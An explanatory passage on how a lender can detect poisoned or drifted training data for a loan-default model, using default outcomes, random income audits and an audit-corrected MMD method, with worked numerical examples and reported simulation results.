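Later outcomes can expose poison that looked harmless when it arrived. Suppose a poisoned model predicts a 5% default risk for loans ending in 77, but the dishonest broker's new clients have a 30% risk. Ten such loans would produce three defaults on average. If the risk really were 5%, three or more defaults would happen only about 1% of the time. Three defaults would therefore be strong evidence against the model's estimate, but the lender would already have lost money on those loans.

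A known event can explain a change, but the lender should check that the right records have changed. If a factory closes, defaults should rise among its former workers and not among borrowers elsewhere. The absence of a change can also be suspicious. Suppose 200 borrowers in the batch worked at the factory, and the closure should have raised their default rate from 5% to 30%. If the books show 10 defaults among them instead of about 60, an insider may have hidden the rest.

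### What an audit adds

An audit compares records with the facts, so it can distinguish a poisoned batch from one that has drifted naturally, even when their distributions are identical. In the earlier batch, 22% of applicants have low incomes. If a weaker economy is the cause, the applicants' tax returns will confirm those incomes. If an attacker inserted 400 false records, a random audit of 200 loans will include about eight of them.

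If honest mistakes normally make 2% of incomes wrong, the auditors expect four errors in a clean sample and about 12 in the poisoned one. A sample from a clean batch would contain 12 or more errors in only about one audit in 1,000. The auditors should also note which broker each error came from, because 12 errors from one broker suggest a different cause than one error from each of 12 brokers.

Audits can't detect an attacker who submits only true records, chosen to mislead the model. A broker could send the lender only those clients with large loans who seem certain to repay, and every document would be genuine. To detect this, the lender would have to compare the broker's clients with similar borrowers from other sources.

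A batch can also contain both drift and poison. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) proposes a way to use a small audit to correct an MMD comparison for contamination. The method starts with an automatic score between 0 and 1 for every record, meant to indicate whether the record is genuine. These scores may be poor, so a random audit is used to measure their error, and the method applies the resulting correction to the whole batch.

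The same calculation works for a simple count. Suppose an attacker has inserted 1,000 false low earners into a batch of 10,000. Of the other 9,000 applicants, 1,800 (20%) have low incomes, so the batch appears to contain 2,800 low earners (28%). The automatic system gives every low earner a score of 0.75 and everyone else a score of 1.

1. Add up the low earners' scores: 2,800 × 0.75 = 2,100.
2. Audit 200 random records. A typical sample has 56 low earners, of whom 36 are genuine.
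3. Subtract their total score from the number of genuine ones: 36 − 42 = −6.
4. The audit covers one record in 50, so multiply by 50 and add the result to the first total: 2,100 − 300 = 1,800.

The same steps give 9,000 genuine records in all, so the corrected share of low earners is 20%, the same as in the reference. The lender can conclude that the poison explains the difference. If the corrected share were 24%, real incomes would probably have fallen as well.

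The correction is most useful when the audit is too small to rely on alone. Here the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 points if the lender used only the audited records.

For MMD, Gligić and Farahi apply the correction to the sums of similarities between records. They prove that the corrected sums are right on average no matter how poor the scores are, as long as the audit is random and its findings are correct. In a simulation where the clean part of the data matched the reference, ordinary MMD increasingly overstated the difference as contamination rose. The corrected version stayed close to the value calculated from the true status of every record.

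They also used the method to fit a line to contaminated data. Over 200 simulated datasets, the average error in the estimated line was 0.110 with the correction, 0.169 with only the audited records and 1.449 with ordinary least squares. The automatic scores were weak, with an AUROC of 0.66.

Many of the experiments involved far more contamination than the lender is likely to face, up to 80% of the data. If only 100 of 10,000 records are false, an audit of 200 finds two on average, and often none or one, so the correction is very uncertain. Gligić and Farahi also studied only one source of contamination at a time and left adversarial changes for future work. If an attacker alters genuine records, for example by lowering the recorded incomes of high earners, the remaining genuine records contain too few high earners, and the corrected batch can still differ from the reference even without real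 drift.
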